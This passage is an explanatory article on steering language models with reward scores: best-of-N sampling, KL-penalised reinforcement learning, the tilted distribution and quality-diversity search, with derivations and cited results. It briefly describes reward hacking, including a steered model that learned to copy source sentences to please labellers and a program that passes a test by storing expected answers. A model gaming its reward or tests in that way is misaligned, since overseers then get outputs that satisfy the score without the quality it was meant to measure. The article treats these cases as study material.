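# Best-of-N sampling and quality-diversity search as alternatives to reinforcement learning for steering language models

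## What does it mean to steer a language model with a reward?

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text and drawing one at random according to those probabilities. Models trained on large bodies of text write fluently, but some of their responses are unhelpful, false or offensive. To get better responses, developers often build a second model that scores them. They most often use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, a family of training methods that adjust a system's parameters to increase the reward it receives. When the scores come from human judgements, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

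Two alternatives leave the language model unchanged. Best-of-N sampling draws several responses and returns the one with the highest score. Quality-diversity search builds a collection of responses that score well and differ from one another in chosen ways.

### Probabilities over responses

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt $x$, the model assigns a probability to each possible first token of the response, then to each possible second token given the first, and so on. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response $y$ gives the probability of the whole response, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. Someone who asks the same model twice for a short poem about rain will usually get two different poems, because each possible poem has only a small probability. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues,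 2019), an OpenAI paper whose approach much later work followed, starts from this description of a language model.

Steering changes how likely a language model is to give each possible response. The model before any steering is called the *reference model*, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It has usually had further training after learning from web text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline in which developers first fine-tune the web-trained model on examples of good responses, then use the result as the reference model.

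### A score learned from comparisons

Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggle to score individual texts consistently, so they asked labellers to pick the best of four. Comparing pairs later became the norm. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, released 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Developers use choices like these to fit a *reward model*, which takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x, y)$.

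The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the numbers to the choices. It sets the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Two poems with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives the better poem a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives it 95%.

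Fitting means finding the scores that make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. Each comparison contributes a loss of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which is large when the rejected response has the higher score, and gradient descent reduces the total. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. The network is usually a pretrained language model whose output layer has been replaced with a new one that outputs a single number (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) did this with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and made a single pass through the comparisons, since longer training gave no improvement.

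The formula uses only differences between scores, so the scale has no natural zero and a score of 2.3 means nothing by itself. Adding five points to the score of every possible rain poem would leave all the predicted preferences unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged 0.

### Why the score is only a proxy

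A reward model returns a number called the *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is the quality that this number is meant to represent, and the two can diverge at several points.

One problem is the labelling. In the summarisation project of Stiennon and colleagues, labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a set of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%, so many of the labels were open to dispute before anyone fitted a model to them. In an earlier project by Ziegler and colleagues, labellers seem to have used copying as a quick check that a summary was accurate, and the steered model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. The labellers preferred its output to human-written summaries in 96% of cases for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues took this as evidence that the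 labellers were measuring something other than the quality the researchers had in mind.

The Bradley-Terry formula also introduces distortions. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it does not allow for ties, assumes that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C will prefer A to C, and reduces helpfulness, accuracy and safety to one number. Learned scores also tend to favour longer responses.

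Liu and colleagues write the true reward as the learned score plus an error term. This error can be small on average over the training comparisons but large for particular responses, so searching for the highest score tends to find responses whose learned score is too high. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the gap between the learned and true rewards by using a large reward model in place of humans. They treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward and trained smaller reward models on its choices to serve as proxies. As they optimised the proxy harder, the gold reward first rose and then fell, under both best-of-N and reinforcement learning.

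### Measuring how far the model has moved

Steering shifts probability from some responses to others. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures the size of the shift:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

We get the KL divergence by drawing responses from the steered distribution, dividing each one's probability after steering by its probability before, and averaging the logarithms of those ratios. The unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

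Suppose that a rain poem either rhymes or does not, and that the reference model rhymes half the time. Steering it to rhyme 90% of the time gives

$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368 \text{ nats}.$$

Steering it to always rhyme gives a divergence of $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. If the reference model had rhymed in only one poem out of a hundred, the divergence would be $\ln 100$, about 4.6 nats. The rarer the wanted responses were to begin with, the larger the divergence. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) shows the same effect in a toy model with eight possible outputs, where rewarding rare outputs produces a much larger divergence than rewarding common ones when the range of rewards is held fixed.

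Developers like to keep the divergence small because a small value implies that the steered model retains most of the reference model's capabilities, according to *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). But the measure is crude. Gao and colleagues point out that a change that doesn't affect the reward still adds to the divergence, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little to it.

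### Trading reward against distance

Maximising the score with no other constraint has an unwelcome solution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best distribution by that standard puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response. A perfect reward model would not help: everyone who asked for a poem about rain would get the same poem. The standard objective therefore charges for distance from the reference model:

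$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \; - \; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The constant $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence from the original model. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty: it discourages the model from collapsing onto a narrow set of responses, and it keeps the model's output close to the kind of text that the reward model was trained on. In one experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, labellers judged only the style of a continuation, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

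This objective has an exact solution, the *tilted distribution*:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

It multiplies each response's original probability by the exponential of its reward, and dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) sets out a version of it. Solving the formula for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective makes $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, which leaves

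$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Any other distribution falls short of the optimum by exactly $\beta$ times its divergence from the tilted distribution $\pi^*$.

In the rhyming example, suppose a rhymed poem earns a reward of 1, an unrhymed one earns 0, and $\beta = 1$. The tilted distribution then rhymes 73% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.731 minus a penalty of 0.111, or 0.620 in total. The reference model scores 0.5 on the same objective. A model that always rhymes scores only 0.307, because a penalty of 0.693 offsets most of its reward of 1. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 raises the optimal share of rhymed poems to 88%, and at 0.1 nearly every poem rhymes.

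With two outcomes, this calculation can be done by hand. For real text, the obstacle is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response. Ziegler and colleagues worked with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and continuations of 24 tokens, which allows about $10^{113}$ continuations. Writing one token at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because deciding how much to favour "grey" as the opening word of the poem requires the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over all the poems that the reference model might write from that word on. Phan and colleagues therefore treat direct sampling from the tilted distribution as unavailable.

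Ziegler and colleagues estimated the reward of the ideal distribution by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$, but large divergences required more samples than was practical. At a divergence of 10 nats, a typical response from the ideal distribution is about 22,000 times ($e^{10}$) more likely under that distribution than under the reference model, so samples from the reference model rarely include one.

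Korbak and colleagues describe two ways to approximate the tilted distribution. Training adjusts the model's weights to bring its distribution close to the tilted one, while sampling methods keep the original model and change how they select from its output. Best-of-N is a sampling method, and a softened version of it picks one of the $N$ samples at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) prove in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* that the output of this softened version approaches the tilted distribution as $N$ goes to infinity. Quality-diversity search aims to produce a varied collection rather than match a distribution.

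### One poem, three methods

Take a user who types "Write a short poem about rain."

PPO (proximal policy optimization), long the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose, trains the model before the user sends a prompt. The developer has the model answer many prompts, scores the answers with the reward model, subtracts the KL penalty, and adjusts the model's weights in small steps so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The user then gets a single sample from the adjusted model, which also answers everyone else's questions, on any subject, with the same weights.

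Under best-of-N with $N = 16$, the reference model writes sixteen rain poems, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score, even if none of them is good. The other fifteen are discarded, and the reference model stays the same for the next request. OpenAI researchers used the method early on for summarisation and in WebGPT, a system that answered questions by browsing the web.

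Quality-diversity search suits a user who wants a range of poems to choose from. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) applies it to poetry and other forms of writing, using an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites. The system keeps an archive divided into cells, for instance one for each combination of genre and tone. It picks a poem from the archive at random and has a language model write a variation on it. A language model then scores the new poem's quality and assigns it to a cell. The new poem goes in if that cell is empty or holds a poem with a lower score. After many rounds, the archive might hold a sombre haiku and a cheerful limerick, each the highest-scoring poem found so far for its cell.

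Best-of-N and quality-diversity search avoid training the model that writes the poems (the generator) on the reward, but they still rely on other trained models to judge its output. The reward model that ranks the sixteen poems is a neural network that developers train by gradient descent on human comparisons, just as they would for PPO. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, the judge is a fine-tuned language model that answers questions about the text.

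### Scores that a program can check

Some tasks don't need a learned score. A unit test can check whether a sorting function returns the right output, and a program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. According to Liu and colleagues, such rewards are often just a 0 or 1 from a verifier. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making a task checkable wherever possible, because a checking program returns the same score every time, uses almost no compute, and is harder to exploit than a learned scorer. All three methods can use either kind of score. With a reliable unit test, for example, best-of-N means generating programs until one passes.

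Liu and colleagues note that the hard part with a learned reward is estimating quality from noisy judgements, whereas with a checkable reward it may be finding any response that passes. A check can also be only a proxy for what we want. For example, a test that tries three inputs will pass a program that merely stores the three expected answers. Such tests also can't measure most of what people want from writing. A few lines of code can confirm that the rain poem has four lines and mentions rain, but judging whether it is worth reading takes a person or a learned score.

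## How does best-of-N sampling work, and how close does it come to the best possible policy?

Best-of-N sampling has one setting, the number of samples $N$. Given a prompt $x$, the procedure is:

1. Draw $N$ responses, $y_1, \dots, y_N$, independently from the reference model.
2. Score each one with the reward model.
3. Return the response with the highest score, choosing at random if several tie.

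Best-of-N sampling needs only text from the model, not its weights or token probabilities. It uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score leaves the winner unchanged.

Best-of-N can return different responses to the same prompt, some more often than others, so it defines a probability distribution over responses, as the reference model does. Researchers call any such distribution a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. At $N = 1$ the policy is the reference model. Larger values of $N$ give higher scores but move the policy further from the reference model, and some other policy might score higher still at the same distance.

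### The distribution of the winner

Beirami and colleagues derive the best-of-$N$ policy by ordering all possible responses from lowest to highest score. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments in that order, each as long as the response's probability under the reference model. A uniformly random point then lands in a response's segment as often as the reference model writes that response. Drawing $N$ responses is therefore equivalent to drawing $N$ random points, and best-of-$N$ selects the response whose segment contains the rightmost point.

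Each point falls below a position $t$ with probability $t$, so all $N$ do so with probability $t^N$. Write $F(y)$ for the probability that the reference model produces a response scoring no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ for the probability that it produces one scoring strictly lower. The stretch belonging to $y$ runs from $F^-(y)$ to $F(y)$. If no two responses share a score, the rightmost point lands there with probability

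$$\pi_N(y \mid x) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N.$$

For example, a model might have only three possible responses, with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 in rising order of score. Under best-of-4, the worst response has probability $0.3^4 = 0.008$, the middle one $0.9^4 - 0.3^4 = 0.648$, and the best one $1 - 0.9^4 = 0.344$. The best response is now more than three times as likely as before, and the worst rarely appears.

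Real models spread their probability over a vast number of responses, each with a very narrow stretch. A single number $u$ then describes where a response stands: its quantile, the share of the reference model's output that scores lower. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of a response at quantile $u$ by about

$$\frac{\pi_N(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \approx N u^{N-1}.$$

For $N = 4$, a response at the very top becomes four times as likely, one at the median half as likely, and one at the 25th percentile a sixteenth as likely. Responses above the 63rd percentile become more likely, and those below it become less likely. For any $N$, no response becomes more than $N$ times as likely. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) includes a table of bounds on several measures of distance besides the KL divergence. One of them,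 the total variation distance, is the share of probability that moves from some responses to others. It is at most 47% for best-of-4 and 78% for best-of-16.

### How far it moves from the reference model

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio above, taken over the responses that best-of-N returns. The logarithm of $N u^{N-1}$ is $\log N + (N-1)\log u$. The winner's quantile is the largest of $N$ uniform draws, and the logarithm of that largest draw averages $-1/N$. The divergence comes out at

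$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The $\log N$ term is the log of the ratio for a winner at the very top of the range, where the ratio is $N$. The subtracted term, which approaches 1 nat as $N$ grows, accounts for winners that fall slightly below the top.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, an early account of the mathematics of best-of-N, uses the divergence to measure how much optimisation has taken place. Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula for this divergence, which researchers had used for years as if it were exact, is only an upper bound. Its derivation relies on the unstated assumption that every response is improbable.

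Their counterexample has two equally likely outcomes, one with reward 1 and one with reward 0. For example, suppose the rain poem is equally likely to rhyme or not, and the reward depends only on rhyme. Best-of-N returns an unrhymed poem only when all $N$ samples fail to rhyme, which happens with probability $2^{-N}$. At $N = 4$ the returned poem rhymes 93.75% of the time, and the exact divergence is 0.459 nats, while the formula gives 0.636. At $N = 1{,}000$ the formula gives 5.9 nats, but the exact divergence is still below $\log 2$, or 0.693 nats, because that is the divergence of a policy that always rhymes, and best-of-N can only approach that policy.

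The same thing happens, usually on a smaller scale, with any finite set of responses. Within the part of the interval that belongs to one response, the weight $N u^{N-1}$ rises from left to right. The formula includes this rise in the KL divergence, even though every point in that part produces the same text. Merging points that produce the same text can never increase a KL divergence, a fact called the data processing inequality. Mroueh uses this inequality to extend the bound to reward models that give several responses the same score, and to infinite sets of responses. The formula is exact when the set of responses is infinite, each response has its own score, and the scores vary continuously.

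The difference matters more for some prompts than for others. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no response has probability above $\delta$, the formula overstates the divergence by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. With $N = 16$ and no response likelier than one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats, so the formula is almost exact when the prompt asks for a poem. They also tested Gemma 9B, a Google model, on prompts that included "What is the capital of France?". The model usually gives one of a few answers to such a question, and the formula was already very inaccurate at around 20 samples.

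There is a better estimate for anyone who can look up the reference model's probability $\varepsilon$ for the winning response. The quantity

$$\log \frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^N}{\varepsilon},$$

averaged over many winners, is also an upper bound on the divergence. For a response that the model gives half the time, it settles at $\log 2$ however large $N$ becomes. For very improbable responses it is too high by almost a full nat. Beirami and colleagues propose a corrected version that removes this excess, and it tracked the exact divergence closely in their numerical tests. They conjecture that its average never falls below the true value. They had no proof, but tens of thousands of random trials agreed.

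Published comparisons often plot reward against divergence and use the formula to calculate best-of-N's divergence. The true divergence is never larger than the formula's value, so best-of-N does at least as well as those plots indicate.

### How often it wins

The win rate has an even shorter derivation. To compare best-of-N with the reference model, draw $N + 1$ responses from the reference model, hand $N$ of them to best-of-N, and keep one as the opponent. All the draws come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best of the lot. The lone opponent is the best with probability $1/(N+1)$, and best-of-N wins the rest:

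$$\text{win rate} \le \frac{N}{N+1}.$$

This is also an upper bound, because ties lower the win rate. Suppose the score only measures whether a poem rhymes, and the reference model writes rhymed poems half the time. Best-of-N with a large $N$ almost always returns a rhymed poem, so it ties with the reference model in about half of the comparisons. Each tie counts as half a win, and the win rate levels off at 75%. In general, as $N$ grows, the shortfall from 100% approaches half the probability that the reference model produces a response with the top score. These win rates are based on the same score that was used to pick the response, and a person comparing the two texts might disagree with it.

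The table gives both bounds. The last column shows the average gain in reward, in standard deviations, if the reference model's rewards follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

| $N$ | KL divergence, at most (nats) | Win rate, at most | Average gain, Gaussian rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 3.24 |

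The gains in reward shrink quickly as $N$ grows. The first four samples raise reward by more than one standard deviation. Going from 16 samples to 64 adds 0.58 standard deviations, and going from 64 to 1,000 adds 0.90 but raises the win rate by less than 1.5 percentage points. Once $N$ is large, each doubling adds about 0.69 nats of divergence.

### Why the gain grows so slowly

For large $N$ and Gaussian rewards, the gain grows roughly as the square root of $\log N$. Experiments on best-of-N and on reinforcement learning had found a similar pattern, with reward rising as the square root of the KL divergence. Mroueh proves that this is a ceiling on every policy, however someone arrives at it. If the reference model's rewards have standard deviation $\sigma$ and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, then

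$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] \le \sigma \sqrt{2\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

In the Gaussian case, the ceiling follows from the objective solved in the previous section. For any policy, average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence is at most $\beta \log Z$. For Gaussian rewards, $\beta \log Z$ equals the reference model's average reward plus $\sigma^2 / 2\beta$, so any policy's gain over the reference model is at most $\beta D_{\text{KL}} + \sigma^2/2\beta$ for every $\beta$. This bound is smallest at $\beta = \sigma/\sqrt{2 D_{\text{KL}}}$, which gives the ceiling $\sigma\sqrt{2 D_{\text{KL}}}$.

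A better algorithm therefore cannot make the reward grow faster than the square-root rate. Faster growth is possible only if the reference model's rewards have heavier tails, meaning that it produces exceptionally good responses more often.

When rewards are Gaussian, the tilted distribution reaches the ceiling exactly, so the ceiling is the largest gain possible at a given divergence. Best-of-16 gains 1.77 standard deviations, which is 92% of the 1.92 possible at its divergence. Best-of-N achieves 91% of the possible gain at $N = 4$ and 94% at $N = 1{,}000$.

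### It can only find what the model already writes

Suppose a fraction $p$ of the reference model's responses to some prompt are good enough. One sample fails with probability $1-p$, and all $N$ fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance that the batch holds at least one good response is

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

If each sample has probability $p = 0.01$ of being good, a batch of 4 samples contains at least one good response 3.9% of the time. This rises to 14.9% for 16 samples and 47.4% for 64. It takes 69 samples to exceed a 50% chance and 299 to reach 95%. A batch of 100 samples contains one good response on average, but 37% of such batches contain none.

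In the win-rate table, best-of-16 beats the reference model in up to 94% of comparisons, yet on this prompt it produces no good response 85% of the time. This is possible because the best of sixteen poor responses still beats most other poor responses. A high win rate is therefore weak evidence that a user got what they needed, especially on hard prompts. The calculation also covers only whether a good response appears in the batch. The scorer must still rank it first, which a unit test may do reliably and a learned score may not.

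Best-of-N needs a very large $N$ to find rarer responses. In one example from Beirami and colleagues, a model has five possible responses. The best has probability 0.0001, and the others share the rest equally. As $N$ grows, best-of-N soon settles on the second-best response, and its divergence levels off at about 1.4 nats until $N$ reaches several hundred. The divergence then climbs again as the best response begins to appear, though best-of-N is not likely to select that response until $N$ nears 10,000. Someone who stopped at a hundred samples would see a flat curve and might reasonably conclude that more samples wouldn't help.

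A better way of choosing among the samples does not remove the limit. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, consider every method that can only draw responses from the reference model and score them. Such a method needs on the order of ten thousand draws to find a response that appears once in ten thousand. If the target policy makes some responses $M$ times as likely as the reference model does, there are cases in which any such method needs about $M$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, to come close to the target's win rate, even with a perfect scorer.

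### The highest win rate at a given distance

People's choices between two responses show which one is better, but they show how much better less reliably. The win rate depends only on which response ranks higher, so Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, looked for the policy with the highest possible win rate against the reference model at each KL divergence. They wanted to know whether best-of-N was worth training a model to imitate.

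Their argument reuses the tilted distribution. A response at quantile $u$ beats a fresh draw from the reference model with probability $u$, so a policy's win rate is the average quantile of its responses. Maximising the average quantile, minus a penalty on the KL divergence, is the standard objective with the quantile in place of the reward. The solution multiplies each response's original probability by a weight proportional to $e^{cu}$, where the constant $c$ plays the part of $1/\beta$. This optimal policy has

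$$\text{win rate} = \frac{(c-1)e^c + 1}{c\,(e^c - 1)}, \qquad D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{(c-1)e^c + 1}{e^c - 1} - \log \frac{e^c - 1}{c}.$$

Best-of-4 has a divergence of $\log 4 - 3/4 = 0.636$ nats. At that divergence, solving the second formula numerically gives $c \approx 4.92$, and the first formula then gives the best possible policy a win rate of 0.804. Best-of-4's win rate is 0.800, less than half a percentage point lower.

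The gap is widest at $N = 2$, where best-of-N has a win rate of 66.7% and the best possible policy has about 67.6%. At $N = 16$, the two win rates are within about 0.01 percentage points of each other.

The two policies weight responses similarly but not identically. Best-of-4 multiplies the probability of a top response by 4.0, while the optimum multiplies it by 4.95. At the median, the factors are 0.50 for best-of-4 and 0.42 for the optimum, and at the 25th percentile they are 0.06 and 0.12. The optimum therefore gives somewhat more weight to both the very best responses and the bad ones. Since both policies place most of their probability near the top, these differences hardly affect the average quantile.

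Gui and colleagues assume that rewards vary continuously, which is not true of any real model, but they show that the resulting error approaches zero as the probability of the most likely response falls. Best-of-N stays close to the optimum even for a model with only three responses, with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. In that case, best-of-4 wins 71.7% of comparisons at a divergence of 0.445 nats, while the optimal policy at the same divergence wins about 72.4%. Beirami and colleagues plotted the full curves for this model and also found them strikingly close.

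Sampling until a response passes a fixed threshold, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat, gets more reward per sample than best-of-N but less per nat of divergence from the reference model. If a fraction $w$ of responses pass, it needs $1/w$ draws on average, wins $1 - w/2$ of comparisons, and moves $\log(1/w)$ nats from the reference model. With $w = 1/4$, it uses four draws on average and wins 87.5% of comparisons, which is more than best-of-4 wins. But it moves 1.39 nats from the reference model, and best-of-10 wins 90.9% while moving about as far.

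Which of these is important depends on how well a small divergence protects the model's other abilities and habits. Gui and colleagues found that it protects them imperfectly. In their experiments, models with similar estimated divergences differed widely in response length. They think best-of-N has an advantage here because it never computes the divergence. Reinforcement learning has to estimate the divergence from samples and optimise against that estimate, so it can exploit the estimate's errors.

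The choice of win rate also matters, because it counts a narrow win the same as a large one. Gui and colleagues accept that win rate is the wrong target when rewards have a meaningful scale, such as the money a trading program makes. Average reward is then the relevant measure, and on it best-of-N reached 91% to 94% of the ceiling with Gaussian rewards.

### How it relates to the optimum of reinforcement learning

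Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty usually optimizes for average reward, and its exact optimum is the tilted distribution of the raw scores. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that best-of-N approaches this optimum under certain conditions.

Part of their argument holds for any model and any reward. Among policies with KL divergence at most $\Delta$, the optimum is the tilted distribution whose divergence is exactly $\Delta$. Any other policy within the limit that earns almost the same average reward must be almost the same distribution. This follows from the previous section, where the shortfall is exactly $\beta$ times the divergence from the tilted distribution, so a small shortfall implies a small divergence. To show that best-of-N resembles the optimum, it is therefore enough to show that it earns nearly as much reward.

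That step needs two strong assumptions. The first is that the reference model draws each of the $m$ tokens in a sequence independently from the same distribution. The second is that the reward of a sequence is the sum of separate rewards for its tokens. Under these assumptions, only how often each token appears matters, not the order.

The probability that a long sequence has an unusual mixture of tokens shrinks exponentially with its length, at a rate equal to the KL divergence between that mixture and the model's usual one. With $N = e^{m\delta}$ samples of length $m$, the samples will probably include any given mixture within $\delta$ nats per token of the usual one, and hardly any beyond that. Best-of-N returns the sampled mixture with the highest reward. Constrained reinforcement learning also looks for the highest-reward mixture within $\delta$ nats per token, so the two policies end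 up with the same mixture. Yang and colleagues conclude that the divergence between the policies, divided by $m$, goes to zero as $m$ grows.

Dividing by $m$ weakens the result, because the total divergence could still grow with length, only more slowly than the length itself. The number of samples required is a bigger obstacle. In the paper's example, with three possible tokens, sequences of ten tokens and $\delta = 0.11$, the required $N$ is about 3, and the average mixture from best-of-3 is already very close to the optimum. At the same $\delta$, a response of 200 tokens would require $e^{22}$ samples, or about 3.6 billion.

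The same paper also reports numerical checks, which are more informative about ordinary values of $N$. For randomly chosen models and rewards with more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence between best-of-N and the optimum stayed below 0.01 nats for every $N$ up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats. Learned rewards may behave differently from random ones, but the pattern fits the exact results on win rate, where best-of-N also does best when there are many possible responses.

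A bound for finite $N$ also exists, but it can be too loose to be useful. For rewards between $-M$ and $M$, Mroueh sets $N = e^{\Delta}$ and bounds the divergence between best-of-N and the constrained optimum by an expression containing $1/\sqrt{N}$ and $e^{2M/\lambda}$. Here $\lambda$ is the penalty that corresponds to the limit $\Delta$. It shrinks as the limit rises, so $e^{2M/\lambda}$ grows with $N$. With rewards spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$ and $N = 16$, the bound is about $10^{20}$ nats.

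The assumption of independent tokens looks least realistic for language, where each word depends on the ones before it. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) removes this assumption. In its model, each token may depend on a fixed number of preceding tokens, and the reward is a sum of local terms, each covering a short run of text. With $N = e^{m\delta}$, the divergence per token between best-of-N and the tilted distribution again goes to zero. The result covers rewards such as a penalty for repeated phrases. It does not cover the case that matters most in practice, a reward model that scores a text as a whole, such as rating whether a poem is worth reading, because that score does not split into local terms. The result also still requires exponentially many samples.

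Balasundaram and Rameshwar also work out when the two policies match exactly for a single output. Best-of-N weights a response by $u^{N-1}$, and the tilted distribution weights it by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the two agree only if the reward is a constant plus $(N-1)\beta \log u$. Such rewards have a hard upper limit, with most responses just below it and exponentially fewer at lower rewards. The exact match also requires a continuous range of outputs. With $d$ equally likely outputs and the same reward function, the divergence between the policies shrinks in proportion to $1/d^2$.

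### What near-optimality leaves open

All these results compare best-of-N with the tilted distribution, which reinforcement learning would produce with unlimited training and a network able to represent it perfectly. An actual PPO run has a finite network, estimated gradients and limited training. Yang and colleagues point out that in experiments best-of-N often achieves a better trade-off between reward and divergence than more elaborate methods. By definition nothing can beat the true optimum on that trade-off, so such results measure how far the trained models fall short of it. Gao and colleagues likewise found that the true reward followed curves of different mathematical forms under best-of-N and under reinforcement learning, whereas the curves would have been the same if both methods had reached the same optimum.

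The reward in these theorems is the score used to select among the N samples. If that score is a flawed proxy for output quality, best-of-N is still nearly optimal at raising the score, but the outputs it selects may not be good.

Sriraman and Block bring the true reward in. They measure the quality of a proxy by its pairwise error $\varepsilon$: roughly, the share of pairs of ordinary responses that the proxy and the true reward put in different orders. They then compare best-of-N with any target policy $\pi^*$ and bound how far its true win rate can fall behind. Up to a constant factor, the shortfall is at most

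$$N \varepsilon \log \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \; + \; \sum_y \big( \pi^*(y) - M\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \big)_+, \qquad M = \frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

The sum adds the excess probability for each response that the target policy makes more than $M$ times as likely as the reference model does. This is the loss from poor coverage, and it falls as $N$ grows. The term $N\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is the loss from errors in the proxy. It rises with $N$ because best-of-N can make a response up to $N$ times as likely, including one that the proxy scores too high.

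Sriraman and Block also prove that, in the worst case, no method that can only sample and score responses can improve on the best balance between these two drawbacks by more than a logarithmic factor. Best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ therefore comes close to the best possible guarantee on the true win rate.

An earlier analysis by Huang and colleagues found that best-of-N is suboptimal and that a more complicated rule does better. They measured average true reward instead of win rate, and assumed that the proxy's squared error was small. The cases where best-of-N does poorly depend on rare responses whose rewards the proxy gets badly wrong. These responses can greatly lower the average reward but barely change the win rate, so this finding does not contradict the more favourable result.

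The guarantee is useful only if the proxy is very accurate. Suppose the target policy returns only good responses and the reference model writes them one time in a hundred. The coverage term in the bound disappears only when $M$ reaches 100, and by then the error term is at least $100\,\varepsilon$. A win rate cannot fall by more than 1, so the bound is informative only if the proxy misorders far fewer than one pair in a hundred. In the summarisation data of Stiennon and colleagues, labellers and researchers disagreed on 23% of comparisons. $N$ also still has to be tuned, because the right value depends on an error rate that nobody can observe without access to the true reward.

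## Why can picking a higher-scoring answer give a worse one?

Under best-of-N, a response can get the highest score because it is good or because the reward model scores it too high. As $N$ grows, the winner's score tends to exceed its quality by a wider margin. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in any decision process that picks the option with the highest estimated value.

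The wiki entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes a simple example in which three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate of their value is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision-maker who picks that option expects 0.85 on average but gets zero.

### Sixty-four responses and a noisy score

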